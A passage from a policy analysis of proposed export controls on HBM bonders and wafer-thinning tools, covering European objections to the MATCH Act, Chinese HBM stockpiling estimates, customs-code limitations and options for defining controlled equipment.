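The Netherlands has led the opposition, mainly on behalf of ASML, which gets about 20 percent of its sales from China. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. It adds that Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure.

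Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He first wants the bill removed from the defence legislation, because he thinks the link makes it much more likely to pass soon. Ten Dutch lawmakers have asked the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

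Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. According to Xinhua, Šefčovič said afterwards that allies must agree controls with each other and not impose them, but he offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing. Germany has a direct stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, has an obvious interest in disagreements between Washington and its allies, though 葉's account from Taiwan describes much the same European reaction.

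The objections concern sovereignty and lithography. They omit Besi's bonders, understandably, because ASML's exposure is much larger. The omission could mean that packaging tools would be easier to concede in a negotiation, or simply that ministers haven't considered them.

The White House has kept some distance from the bill. A senior European official quoted by 葉 said the White House answered EU complaints by describing the bill as an initiative of Congress. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's main Senate sponsor, maintains that China must not get advanced tools to build its own chip industry.

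The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. A newsletter posted a week earlier by Senator Banks's office (2026) suggests that the House included the MATCH Act in a package of amendments. Congress now has to agree on a final text, and 葉 reported on 5 December that Congress hoped to vote before the year-end recess.

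It is unclear which version of the MATCH Act would survive. Recent news reports still describe a 150-day deadline for allies, as in the original bills, while the June amendment gives them 240 days. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the shorter deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the longer one on 28 August. The possible extensions would move these to 28 August and 27 October at the latest.

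## Arguments for and against controlling bonders and wafer-thinning tools

Governments could still put bonders and grinders under a country-wide control, but few public documents contain arguments about these machines specifically. BIS had received 13 comments on the December 2024 rule when the docket closed in March 2025. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on 2024 and 2025 Semiconductor Rules* (2025), written for about 270 American companies that do business in China, covers that rule but does not mention bonders or grinders.

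*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch (CSIS, October 2024), makes the most direct case against controlling packaging tools. CSIS discloses that the study received support from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with an obvious interest in lighter controls. Public proposals to control bonders seem to be rarer, so the case for control rests mostly on facts about the market.

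### Machines with many other uses

Much of the electronics industry uses bonders and grinders. Flash memory in phones consists of thin stacked dies. Image-sensor makers bond one wafer to another, power-device makers thin wafers to reduce electrical resistance, and photonics companies use die bonders to position lasers. A country-wide control on all these machines would require licences for many sales unrelated to AI.

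Industry groups have already complained that BIS's entry for multi-chip design software, the one kind of packaging software it controls, is too broad. The US-China Business Council argued that the entry could also cover general-purpose engineering programs used for consumer electronics, and asked BIS to limit it to software "specially designed" for combining dies. The Semiconductor Industry Association made the same request in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) and called the missing words a drafting error.

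Supporters of controls can reply that a government need only list the machines best suited to HBM. Hanmi's product range suggests this is possible for bonders. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the company showed a bonder for HBM4 production alongside five separate systems for mounting chips in large AI packages. *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5* (Wang, 2026) reports that Hanmi also has a flip-chip bonder for foundries and packaging contractors.

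But product names show only how Hanmi divides its customers. A control would have to be based on a physical difference between the machines, and a buyer might adapt a bonder from one product line to do the work of another. Grinders are even harder to separate by use, because a machine that can thin a DRAM wafer to 25 microns can probably do the same for flash memory. The objection that these tools have harmless uses is therefore stronger for grinders than for HBM bonders.

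### Chinese and other foreign substitutes

A control would cost the seller money and achieve little if Chinese memory makers could easily buy an equivalent machine elsewhere. Hanmi's one Chinese competitor in 2025, PrecisioNext, was unproven in mass production. Its bonders also supported only a few processes, such as stacking with a film between the dies, according to the report that TrendForce relayed. Samsung and Micron make HBM that way, so this limitation alone would not keep a Chinese company out of the market.

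More Chinese companies have since entered the field. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that the country's largest toolmakers are buying their way into hybrid bonding. 박 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, describes Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing using their experience with etching, deposition and polishing to develop machines for hybrid bonding, dicing and wafer thinning. Chinese companies could therefore compete in both bonding and thinning tools. However, *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), AsiaAI.FYI's English digest of 박's article, reports that much of the equipment is in early validation, when customers are still testing whether it works reliably.

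Hybrid bonders also don't directly replace the thermocompression bonders that HBM makers use now. The industry had expected to adopt hybrid bonding with HBM5, but *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that cost and process-control difficulties could delay it. A Chinese hybrid bonder might therefore be ready before memory makers need it, while CXMT still depends on imported thermocompression bonders for HBM3E.

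The other possible substitutes come from US allies. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment suppliers, wrote to the US government in 2021 that unilateral controls are "generally ineffective" when comparable foreign products exist. eeNews Europe's *SEMI urges US to review China export controls* reports that the letter's appendix listed competitive foreign alternatives for nearly every type of equipment and material it covered. The letter predates the HBM controls, but its argument applies well to bonders because the leading suppliers are outside the United States.

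Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not simply buy restricted equipment from Japan, South Korea or Europe, according to CSIS. A useful control on bonders would need cooperation from at least South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and Japan. Japan could restrict most of the supply of grinders alone because its companies lead the market, but grinders also have more harmless customers than bonders do.

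### The CSIS study and its cases

Whitney and colleagues describe two ways Chinese companies respond to controls. The companies can "design out" American technology by buying similar products from Chinese or other foreign suppliers, or "design around" it by developing a method that does not need the restricted product. The study argues that both responses eventually reduce American companies' sales and Washington's influence.

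It found only limited evidence of design-out in advanced packaging, because American companies rarely lead that market. Its best example was silicon carbide wafers, used in power electronics for electric cars. The North Carolina company Wolfspeed had more than 60 percent of the market in 2021, and forecasters expected Chinese output to grow from 180,000 wafers that year to 3.9 million in 2026. But the export controls did not directly affect these wafers, so the example mainly shows that China replaces foreign suppliers even where it can still buy from them.

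The study's main examples of designing around the controls are products that use hybrid bonding. In 2022, Yangtze Memory (YMTC) used the technique to make a flash memory chip with 232 layers, above the US control threshold of 128. The Jasminer X4, a cryptocurrency-mining chip, joined DRAM directly to a processor, and the study calls it the first demonstrated commercial product of its kind. The study also cites Huawei's designs for stacking chips, including a 2019 patent filing for two partly overlapping dies.

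These cases are better evidence of Chinese skill than of what caused it. Apple had planned to put YMTC's memory in iPhones sold in China and dropped the plan shortly after the October 2022 controls, so YMTC must have developed its method before the controls. Huawei also filed its patent too early to be responding to them. Earlier American restrictions on ZTE and Huawei may have encouraged this work, but the study does not separate their effect from that of China's older policy of self-sufficiency or ordinary commercial competition.

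Some of China's packaging capacity also came from a sale that raised little concern at the time. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* describes how the American chip designer AMD sold an 85 percent stake in its only two packaging plants to affiliates of China's Tongfu in 2016 for about $371 million. A new control on bonders would not remove the experience Tongfu has gained since then.

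More recent evidence supports the study's claim that China could lead in parts of packaging. Downing (2026) reports in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* that Beijing has drafted a rule requiring a licence to export technology for bonding 3D flash memory wafers. The rule could affect reported deals in which Samsung and SK hynix would license YMTC's patents. If the deals are real, the world's two largest memory makers think YMTC's method is worth paying for. But YMTC bonds whole wafers, which is a different task from stacking 12 or 16 thin DRAM dies, and owning the patents doesn't mean China can build the machines.

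The 2026 evidence gives less support to the argument that controlling bonders would cause China to replace them, because Chinese toolmakers are already trying to do so even though Chinese buyers can usually import bonders without a US licence. Hsiao attributes the interest in hybrid bonding to controls on front-end tools, which have left denser stacking as one of the few ways for China to narrow the performance gap. Controlling bonders could still speed up the toolmakers' work by guaranteeing them customers who had no better choice.

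Export controls have probably helped Chinese makers of front-end equipment grow. The US-China Business Council points to Naura, whose revenue rose 46 percent in the first half of 2024 and which was the world's sixth-largest toolmaker by early 2025. The council also cites a report that China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment rose from 7.2 percent in 2020 to 13.6 percent. Some of that increase may predate the October 2022 rule, however, and foreign suppliers still had more than 86 percent of the market.

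### Lost sales and research budgets

In the US-China Business Council's member survey, 48 percent of respondents said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls, and 30 percent said they had lost sales to other foreign companies. These are shares of companies, not of revenue, and not all of the council's members are toolmakers. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* concluded that the first two years of controls had a small effect on chipmakers' revenue and a larger one on toolmakers'.

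Trade groups argue that lost sales reduce research spending, which would eventually weaken the companies the controls are supposed to keep ahead. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, American chip companies spend about 20 percent of revenue on research and development. At that rate, a company that lost $200 million in sales would spend $40 million less on research and development.

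This argument is weaker for bonders at the moment. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Hanmi expects demand for its HBM equipment to exceed supply from 2027. If Hanmi can sell every machine it builds to SK hynix, Micron and other customers outside China, losing Chinese orders will cost it little. However, toolmakers have an incentive to overstate demand, and a shortage can end quickly. Hanmi could still suffer if orders elsewhere slowed after China had built its own supply.

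American companies make few of the leading bonders and grinders, so most of the direct losses would fall on allied companies. American parts suppliers could lose business too. The US-China Business Council expects foreign toolmakers to drop them because of the December 2024 foreign direct product rules. It proposed applying those rules only to products in which more than 10 percent of the chips are American. But switching suppliers would not free most toolmakers from US jurisdiction, because BIS also counts chips made elsewhere with American tools.

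### Stacking as a bottleneck

The argument for control is strongest when a manufacturer has poor yields, because it needs more machine time for every stack it can sell. Suppose a company wants 100,000 good 12-layer stacks a month, enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each, and one bonder places 500 dies an hour for 600 hours a month:

stacks to attempt = 100,000 ÷ yield

bonders needed = stacks to attempt × 12 ÷ (500 × 600)

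The company needs about 6 bonders at a yield of 70 percent and 16 at a yield of 25 percent, which is within the range reported for CXMT. Denying CXMT a bonder would therefore reduce its output by less than denying SK hynix one would reduce SK hynix's, but CXMT would have to obtain almost three times as many machines to reach the same output. This assumes the losses happen during or after stacking. If CXMT found most of its bad dies before stacking, they would not take up bonder time.

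The calculation also shows that a buyer would need to get only sixteen machines past the controls, or fewer with a faster bonder. A control that stopped nine-tenths of shipments might still leave a determined buyer with enough equipment for a modest HBM line.

Such a control is easier to enforce when there are few major suppliers. Hanmi reportedly dominates the market for HBM3E bonders, and Whitney and colleagues cite company data giving Besi 74 percent of the market for advanced die placement, which is part of hybrid bonding. But a high market share reflects customers' preferences and doesn't mean that other companies couldn't make a usable machine. Besi already competes with ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa in Singapore. More rivals may follow, as *South Korean suppliers ramp up hybrid bonding R&D beyond HBM5* (Daniel, 2026) describes growing investment in South Korea.

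Supporters can also point to the weakness of end-use rules. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, YMTC and SMIC had used networks of shell companies and partners to deceive exporters and get American equipment. A country-wide control would make this harder because shell companies would also need a licence, but smugglers could still send machines through a third country.

### Joining weaker chips

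Packaging can also make up for some of the front-end tools that China cannot buy. Chipmakers can divide a processor into several smaller dies, called chiplets, and join them in one package. Whitney and colleagues say such a package can match the performance of a leading-edge chip without the most advanced manufacturing. If so, controls on lithography and etching are less effective as long as China can buy good bonders.

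The study accepts this danger but opposes new controls on packaging. It argues that most of the tools are less specialised than those for making transistors, that suppliers are spread across many countries, and that China already has the plants and the know-how. In 2021 China had 134 assembly, test and packaging sites, or 28 percent of the world total. The study recommends subsidising American packaging instead. Both sides think advanced packaging matters, and they disagree mostly about whether a control on bonders could work.

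Joining weaker chips generally takes more silicon and electricity to reach the same performance as a stronger chip. According to the 2024 study, few Chinese chiplet designs had become physical products. China would still benefit from better transistors, so the front-end controls would keep some of their effect.

This argument also conflicts with the proposal to control only a narrow group of HBM machines. A list limited to HBM stacking would leave out the flip-chip and hybrid bonders that companies can use to join processor dies. Adding those bonders would affect many more makers of ordinary electronics. A government would have to decide whether it mainly wanted to limit memory stacks or all dense packaging.

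### Denying the machines or only declaring them

Most of these objections are based on the assumption that a control would stop sales. They apply differently, and some barely apply, to an agreement that would let countries keep buying bonders and grinders but require them to declare the machines.

| Objection | If sales need a licence that governments usually refuse | If owners only have to declare the machines |
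|---|---|---|
| Many harmless products need the same tools | Harmless buyers lose access or wait for a licence | Inspectors have more machines to check |
| China can make substitutes | The control weakens as the substitutes improve | Little force if Chinese-made machines count too |
| Lost sales reduce research | Applies while China remains a large market | Mostly disappears |
| Controls speed up replacement | Chinese toolmakers gain protected customers | Mostly disappears |
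| Foreign rivals take the business | Applies unless other suppliers' governments join | Machines from outside the agreement may go uncounted |

Denying exports can also make China's equipment purchases harder to track. Whitney and colleagues warn that if China stops buying American equipment, Washington will lose the information those sales now provide. A system in which buyers declare their purchases could preserve that information. A concentrated market would make the declarations easier to check, because inspectors could compare them with delivery records from only a few suppliers.

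Some industry proposals already come close to having buyers declare how they will use the items. The US-China Business Council suggested that BIS let buyers with good compliance records receive items for making older DRAM once it had confirmation that the buyers would not use them to produce HBM. BIS would then accept a promise about use instead of refusing the sale, but it would still need a way to check that promise.

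Confidentiality would be a greater concern under a declaration system. A count of Micron's HBM bonders would help Samsung estimate how much memory Micron could produce. In a country with only one HBM maker, publishing the national total would reveal how many that company has. A useful HBM line needs few machines, which is a problem for both systems, since 16 undeclared bonders could matter as much as 16 smuggled ones.

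## Chinese purchases before the controls and what customs data show

A control on bonders would not recover machines that Chinese companies already own, and a long public debate about one would give them time to buy more. HBM buyers had similar warning in 2024. By one estimate, China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, more than half of them in the last month before the controls took effect. This figure can't be checked against public trade statistics, which group HBM with other memory and bonders with unrelated machines.

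### From the first reports to the compliance date

Around the start of August 2024, Reuters reported that the US government was preparing new restrictions on China's chip industry. In another Reuters report, which Dawn reprinted on 6 August as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), three sources said that Huawei, the internet company Baidu and some startups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation of the restrictions and had been buying more of it since early that year. One source put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30 percent in the first half of 2024, according to a reprint by the radio station Hit 96.7. TrendForce's *Chinese Tech Giants Reportedly Stockpile Samsung's HBM ahead of Potential U.S. Restrictions* (2024) gave late August as the earliest date for the restrictions.

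BIS published the rule on 2 December and gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. Buyers therefore had 147 days between the stockpiling report and the compliance date, and the exact definition of the restricted memory was public for the last 29 of them.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the publication of the controls and the compliance date. They estimate a total of 13 million stacks when other suppliers and routes are included. They think Samsung turned to Chinese customers because it had failed to win orders for Western accelerators. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, argues for stricter controls on HBM.

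Some of the buying in early 2024 may have been ordinary demand, since Huawei was already making accelerators in large numbers. The December shipments are harder to explain that way. Samsung would have needed about 93,000 wafers to make 7 million stacks, at eight memory dies per stack and roughly 600 dies per wafer, even if every die worked. Epoch AI, a research group that models AI hardware production, allows five months from starting an HBM wafer to finishing an accelerator, so most of the stacks shipped in December were probably in production or in a warehouse before BIS published the rule.

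An immediate compliance date might have stopped most of those 7 million stacks, though it would also have disrupted sales BIS didn't object to. It would not have affected the stacks Samsung had already delivered. To prevent those deliveries, BIS would have had to keep its plans secret, which is difficult while consulting allies.

### Converting the stockpile into accelerators

Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. This assumes that Huawei got every stack and ruined none. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of its packages work, which gives a lower figure:

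accelerators = stacks × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

13,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 1,040,000

Epoch AI also starts from about 13 million stacks, so its work does not seem to be an independent check on the total.

Another account suggests that Huawei had a somewhat smaller stockpile. According to TrendForce, industry sources told CSIS that Huawei's internal assessment was that it had enough HBM for a full year of production. Patel and colleagues estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 accelerators, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were older 910Bs with four stacks each, a year's production would need 5.8 million stacks, or 7.3 million at an 80 percent yield. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei had 10.4 million stacks. Both accounts could still be right if Huawei had planned to make more accelerators than it did.

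These accounts agree more closely on where the memory came from. CSIS suggested that Huawei had bought much of it from Samsung before the controls, possibly through shell companies. Grunewald and Akula also name Samsung as the main source, and SK hynix as a smaller one.

### How much was left in 2026

Epoch AI estimated the remaining stock by subtracting what Huawei had used in late 2024 and 2025, which it put at 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs:

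stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

That leaves Huawei with 2.8 million of its 10.4 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. This estimate is very sensitive to the packaging yield. At 70 percent, Huawei would have used 8.7 million stacks, and the remainder would make only about 150,000 910Cs.

Smuggled HBM may have let Huawei save more of its stock. Patel and colleagues allege that two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, and believe that the trade stopped after they exposed it. Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled by converting the distributors' unusually high revenue into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Including this memory raises Epoch AI's figure to 430,000 accelerators, but it calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative.

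In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its pre-control HBM during 2026, putting it into 430,000 of the 750,000 accelerators it makes with HBM that year, even though the compliance date was almost two years ago. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They also reported that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography tools, which suggests memory was the more urgent shortage. It is still uncertain whether the stock is gone, because Downing found Huawei shipping HBM from an unnamed source in late November 2026.

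A hidden stock of HBM would be hard to find because it would take up little space. An HBM stack with an area of 100 square millimetres and a height of 0.775 millimetres has a volume of 77.5 cubic millimetres, so about 13 million of them would fill one cubic metre without their packing. If an agreement limited HBM, inspectors could check declared stocks against the sales records of the three main manufacturers.

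### Tools bought in advance

Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, expecting to be put on the Entity List. Most of these tools were probably for making DRAM wafers, because Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT had not yet built up the tooling to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM and was likely still adding HBM equipment. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on wafer fabrication equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022.

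There is less evidence that Chinese firms bought packaging tools early. TrendForce cited a Korean press report of rising demand for Hanmi's bonders from Chinese memory makers, but it gave no number of machines. Patel and colleagues found that CXMT could still buy leading tools for making vias from Japanese suppliers, so it had less reason to hoard them. Evidence of unusual grinder purchases is even harder to find.

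The timing of Besi's sales suggests Chinese companies did not rush to buy hybrid bonders before December 2024. According to Epoch AI, Besi repeatedly reported weak demand from its Chinese markets through 2024. China's share of its sales then rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Buyers may have been preparing for a future control or equipping new packaging lines. Besi also sells machines for ordinary electronics, which may account for some of the increase.

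Chinese companies can also buy early when US allies take longer to adopt a control. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often follow US equipment controls six months late or not at all. In the meantime, American toolmakers cannot sell the controlled tools, while Japanese ones can charge extra for rushed orders.

Chinese buyers may also have bought lithography machines ahead of controls in 2023. The Dutch licensing rule took effect that September, and *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) found a particularly large increase in Chinese imports from the Netherlands in the second half of the year. The increase could also reflect ASML's deliveries of machines that customers had ordered long before.

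### What the customs codes mix together

Customs agencies classify goods under the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of each code are the same worldwide. Heading 8486 covers machines for making wafers, chips and flat panel displays, along with their parts. Most HBM bonders probably fall under subheading 8486.40. UN Statistics Division's *Classification Detail* lists three uses for machines in that subheading: making or repairing masks, assembling chips, and lifting or handling goods such as wafers. Trade figures for the subheading therefore combine thermocompression bonders with robots that carry wafers. OEC's *848640 (Harmonized System 2007 for 6-digit)* puts world trade in the subheading at $10.5 billion in 2023.

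Other tools used to make HBM fall under different customs codes. The notes in USITC's *Nuclear Reactors, Boilers, Machinery and Mechanical Appliances; Parts Thereof*, a chapter of the US tariff schedule, classify dicing saws, die bonders, wire bonders and moulding presses as assembly equipment. They group etchers with wafer-fabrication tools and place most test equipment in a different chapter. They describe wafer grinders as machines that prepare a wafer before fabrication, which doesn't fit a grinder that thins finished HBM wafers.

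Countries can add their own digits to the code, but the extra detail is of limited help. The US codes listed by Drip Capital, a trade-finance company, divide 8486.40 into masks, assembly and handling, and record the number of machines. The assembly category still combines HBM bonders with much simpler wire bonders, and American companies make few HBM bonders anyway. The regional code for Southeast Asia, shown on the Myanmar Trade Portal, combines die bonders, wire bonders and encapsulation machines with automated equipment for moving and storing wafers.

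HBM falls under customs subheading 8542.32, which covers memory chips, including DDR5, graphics memory and flash. Once a packaging site has mounted HBM beside a processor, customs officers will probably classify the whole device as a processor.

The 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent in December 2024 show how much this matters. If each held 16 gigabytes, and the price was the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, their value would be:

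7,000,000 × 16 × $15 = $1.68 billion

Trading Economics' *South Korea Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to China*, which uses UN data, puts South Korea's exports of integrated circuits to China at $43.3 billion in 2025, or about $3.6 billion a month. A shipment worth almost half the monthly average might make that month's total look unusual, but an analyst couldn't tell from the customs code whether the buyers had taken HBM or ordinary memory.

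### Trade figures from 2021 to 2026

David and Stewart combined six customs codes that mostly cover chipmaking equipment, including parts and some test and inspection tools. By this measure, China imported $38.6 billion of equipment in 2021, $35.0 billion in 2022 and $42.5 billion in 2023. Japan supplied $10.7 billion, $9.5 billion and $11.1 billion of this in those years.

The table continues from 2023, in billions of dollars, and uses Chinese import data throughout. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) relays the 2024 total and the 2024 figure for Japan. The other 2024 figures are calculated from the 2025 values and growth rates in Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

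| Source of China's imports | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.1 | 14.3 | 6.4 (first half) |
| Netherlands | 7.5 | – | – |
| Singapore | 6.9 | about 4.9 | 5.7 |
| United States | 5.9 | about 3.0 | about 2.0 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | – | – |
| Malaysia | 2.0 | under 1.7 | 3.4 |
| All sources | 42.5 | 47.1 | – |

The three columns do not form a single series. Nikkei Asia describes Singapore's $5.7 billion in 2025 as a record, but David and Stewart counted $6.9 billion for 2023, so the two sources must have used different sets of codes. The 2024 total also varies by source. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025) puts it at $49.2 billion. Comparisons within one source are safer. By Nikkei Asia's count, imports from Singapore rose by about 17 percent in 2025 and those from Malaysia more than doubled, while direct imports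 from the United States fell by about a third.

Monthly imports can differ greatly from those a year earlier. China's imports under heading 8486 were $4.45 billion in March 2024, up 76 percent from March 2023, according to OEC. Caixin's *Japan's Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026) reports that Japan's shipments of chipmaking equipment to China declined in 2025, while its exports of integrated circuits there rose by nearly 48 percent.

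South Korea exported $32.3 billion of chips to China in the first four months of 2026, according to Korean trade data relayed by Vietnam's WTO Center. China's share of South Korea's chip exports fell from 40.3 percent in 2022 to 27.5 percent in 2025, then recovered to 29.3 percent in those four months. In May 2026, chip exports to China were worth 243 percent more than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's AI chip demand pushes Korea into rare surplus* (2026). In July, the latest month available, exports of all goods to China were $21.7 billion, up 96 percent, according to Pan's *China Reclaims Title of South Korea's Largest Export Market in July* (2026).

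### One flow reported by both sides

Singapore reported exporting $9.0 billion of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, but China recorded only $6.9 billion from Singapore. China recorded more from Malaysia than Malaysia reported exporting, $2.0 billion compared with $0.7 billion. David and Stewart think some of Singapore's exports are re-exports, meaning goods made elsewhere and shipped to China through Singapore.

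Some of the goods in Singapore's export figure probably come from Malaysia. China records $8.9 billion in imports from the two countries combined, while they report $9.7 billion in exports to China, which reduces the gap from $2.1 billion to $0.8 billion. Japan's reported exports match China's record at $11.1 billion, and the worldwide totals are also close, at $42.3 billion and $42.5 billion. The main difference is therefore in the recorded origin of the equipment, not the total amount. An analyst who added Singapore's export figure to China's import figure for Malaysia could count some machines twice.

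This is a particular problem for bonders. A bonder that the Dutch company Besi built in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore could appear as Malaysian in Chinese records and as Singaporean in the exporter's, and neither record would show that a Dutch company made it.

### Other explanations for rising sales

Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that imports from Malaysia jumped mainly because American toolmakers were expanding their factories in Southeast Asia. CSIS describes that expansion as partly an effort to keep supplying China without breaking the letter of US law. Both may be right, but the import figures don't show why the companies expanded. They also don't show whether a machine needed a licence or had one.

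The three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. Even if they made all the machines that China imported from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia that year, those machines would account for only about $11 billion. The rest presumably came from plants in other countries, services, or goods outside the customs codes that Nikkei Asia counted.

Ordinary demand also explains a good deal of the buying. Silverado Policy Accelerator reports that China accounted for 42 percent of world spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from 34 percent in 2023. David and Stewart link the growth in 2023 to new plants for older chips, and much of the equipment for those plants was never restricted. Import figures also include tools for foreign-owned plants in China, such as SK hynix's in Wuxi.

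For Korean memory, price is the most important alternative. The Korea Times cites a Morgan Stanley figure that the price of 16-gigabyte DDR5 memory had risen by 682 percent, to 7.8 times its earlier level. The value of chip exports to China in May had risen to 3.4 times its earlier level:

3.43 ÷ 7.82 = 0.44

If every exported chip had risen in price as much as DDR5, South Korea would have sent China less than half as many chips as a year before. The increase in value is therefore not evidence of extra HBM. The calculation is not a realistic estimate of volume, because customers with long-term contracts probably paid less and the two figures may cover different periods. The same caution applies to 2024, when the value of memory shipments worldwide rose by 79 percent, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *2024 Trends in Global Semiconductor Trade*.

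Re-exports affect trade data for chips as well as tools. South Korea sent $17.3 billion of chips to Hong Kong in the first four months of 2026, more than half as much as it sent to mainland China. Korean statistics list Hong Kong separately, so the mainland figures omit any chips later re-exported there from Hong Kong.

A fall in imports is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the controls were working, that buyers were using up their stockpiles, or that they had switched to Chinese machines, whose domestic sales do not appear in customs data. Imports from Japan fell by 2.9 percent in the first half of 2025, while TrendForce reports that the revenue of China's listed toolmakers rose by 30.9 percent. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) describes strong demand from memory, logic and packaging plants for Chinese tools.

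Evidence of a gap in the controls would be more convincing if imports of one restricted tool jumped shortly before a deadline, came from a country that had not yet adopted the control, and dropped afterwards. The Dutch lithography figures for 2023 come fairly close to showing the jump before a deadline. The customs codes for bonders are too broad to check for this pattern.

### What finer codes and serial numbers would add

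An HBM production line is also too small to stand out in these totals. At an assumed price of $3 million each, 16 bonders would cost $48 million, about 0.1 percent of China's equipment imports in 2024. Analysts could track thermocompression bonders if they had a separate customs code that recorded the number of machines. South Korea and Singapore could add one to their national codes before the six-digit system changes. A code for HBM that recorded the number of stacks and their capacity would let analysts separate volume from price.

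Hanmi probably makes most of the HBM bonders that South Korea exports, so governments might agree to share figures on these exports only with each other or with inspectors.

Even more detailed customs codes would not show what happened to a machine after it arrived. If toolmakers reported the serial number of every bonder they delivered, and plants reported the numbers of those they installed, an inspector could recognise the same machine in Malaysian, Singaporean and Chinese records and count it once. A bonder bought before a deadline and left in a warehouse would appear as delivered but not installed, which would help distinguish stockpiling from expansion.

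A register of serial numbers could overstate capacity unless inspectors checked which machines were running. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers were taking parts from some machines to repair others.

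## Defining a packaging tool by parameters, by name or by process

A register of bonders needs a definition that toolmakers, chip plants and inspectors all interpret the same way. Drafters can define a machine by its measurable performance, by its type and purpose, or by the manufacturing process it carries out. Many US entries for chipmaking equipment combine these approaches. For example, the entry for via etchers specifies a purpose and three performance limits.

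### What each kind of entry requires

| Entry written by | Customs officer | Exporter | Inspector at a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Compares a data sheet with the limits, but can't test a machine in a crate | Compares its own test results with the limits | Can test the machine if governments agree on a method |
| Type and purpose | Compares the name on the invoice with the list | Has to decide what its engineers designed the machine to do | Can see the current use, but needs design records to judge the original purpose |
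| Process | Learns little from the crate | May have to find out what the customer will make | Can watch the production line or examine the product |

An inspector can check some parameters on site. Besi's data sheet for a thermocompression bonder, *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, lists a self-check of placement accuracy, but an inspector who relied on that check would be trusting the toolmaker's software.

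A machine's purpose is harder to prove. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD TCB* describes a bonder "specifically designed for heterogeneous integration", joining different dies in one package, side by side or stacked. If an entry covered only bonders "specially designed" for HBM, ASMPT could argue that it designed this one for a wider range of work. Nuclear supplier lists use a similar phrase, "especially designed or prepared".

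Some US entries define equipment by process. One paragraph of 3B001 covers equipment designed to make a metal contact by depositing tungsten and treating the surface with a hydrogen or ammonia plasma, all in one chamber. The exporter only has to know what the equipment is designed to do. An entry that depended on the process the customer actually ran would work more like an end-use control. A process also leaves evidence in the product, which helps inspectors. They could cut open a memory stack and see whether solder or direct copper bonds joined the dies.

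Governments can help customs officers by linking a control list to tariff codes. China's commerce ministry and customs agency used the 2026 tariff to update their licensing catalogue in 商务部's *公布 2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). These links need updating, and China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026) lists revised customs codes among the main changes from the previous year. Officers can use a code only to choose which shipments to examine, because HBM bonders share codes with much simpler machines.

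### Parameters that BIS had to correct

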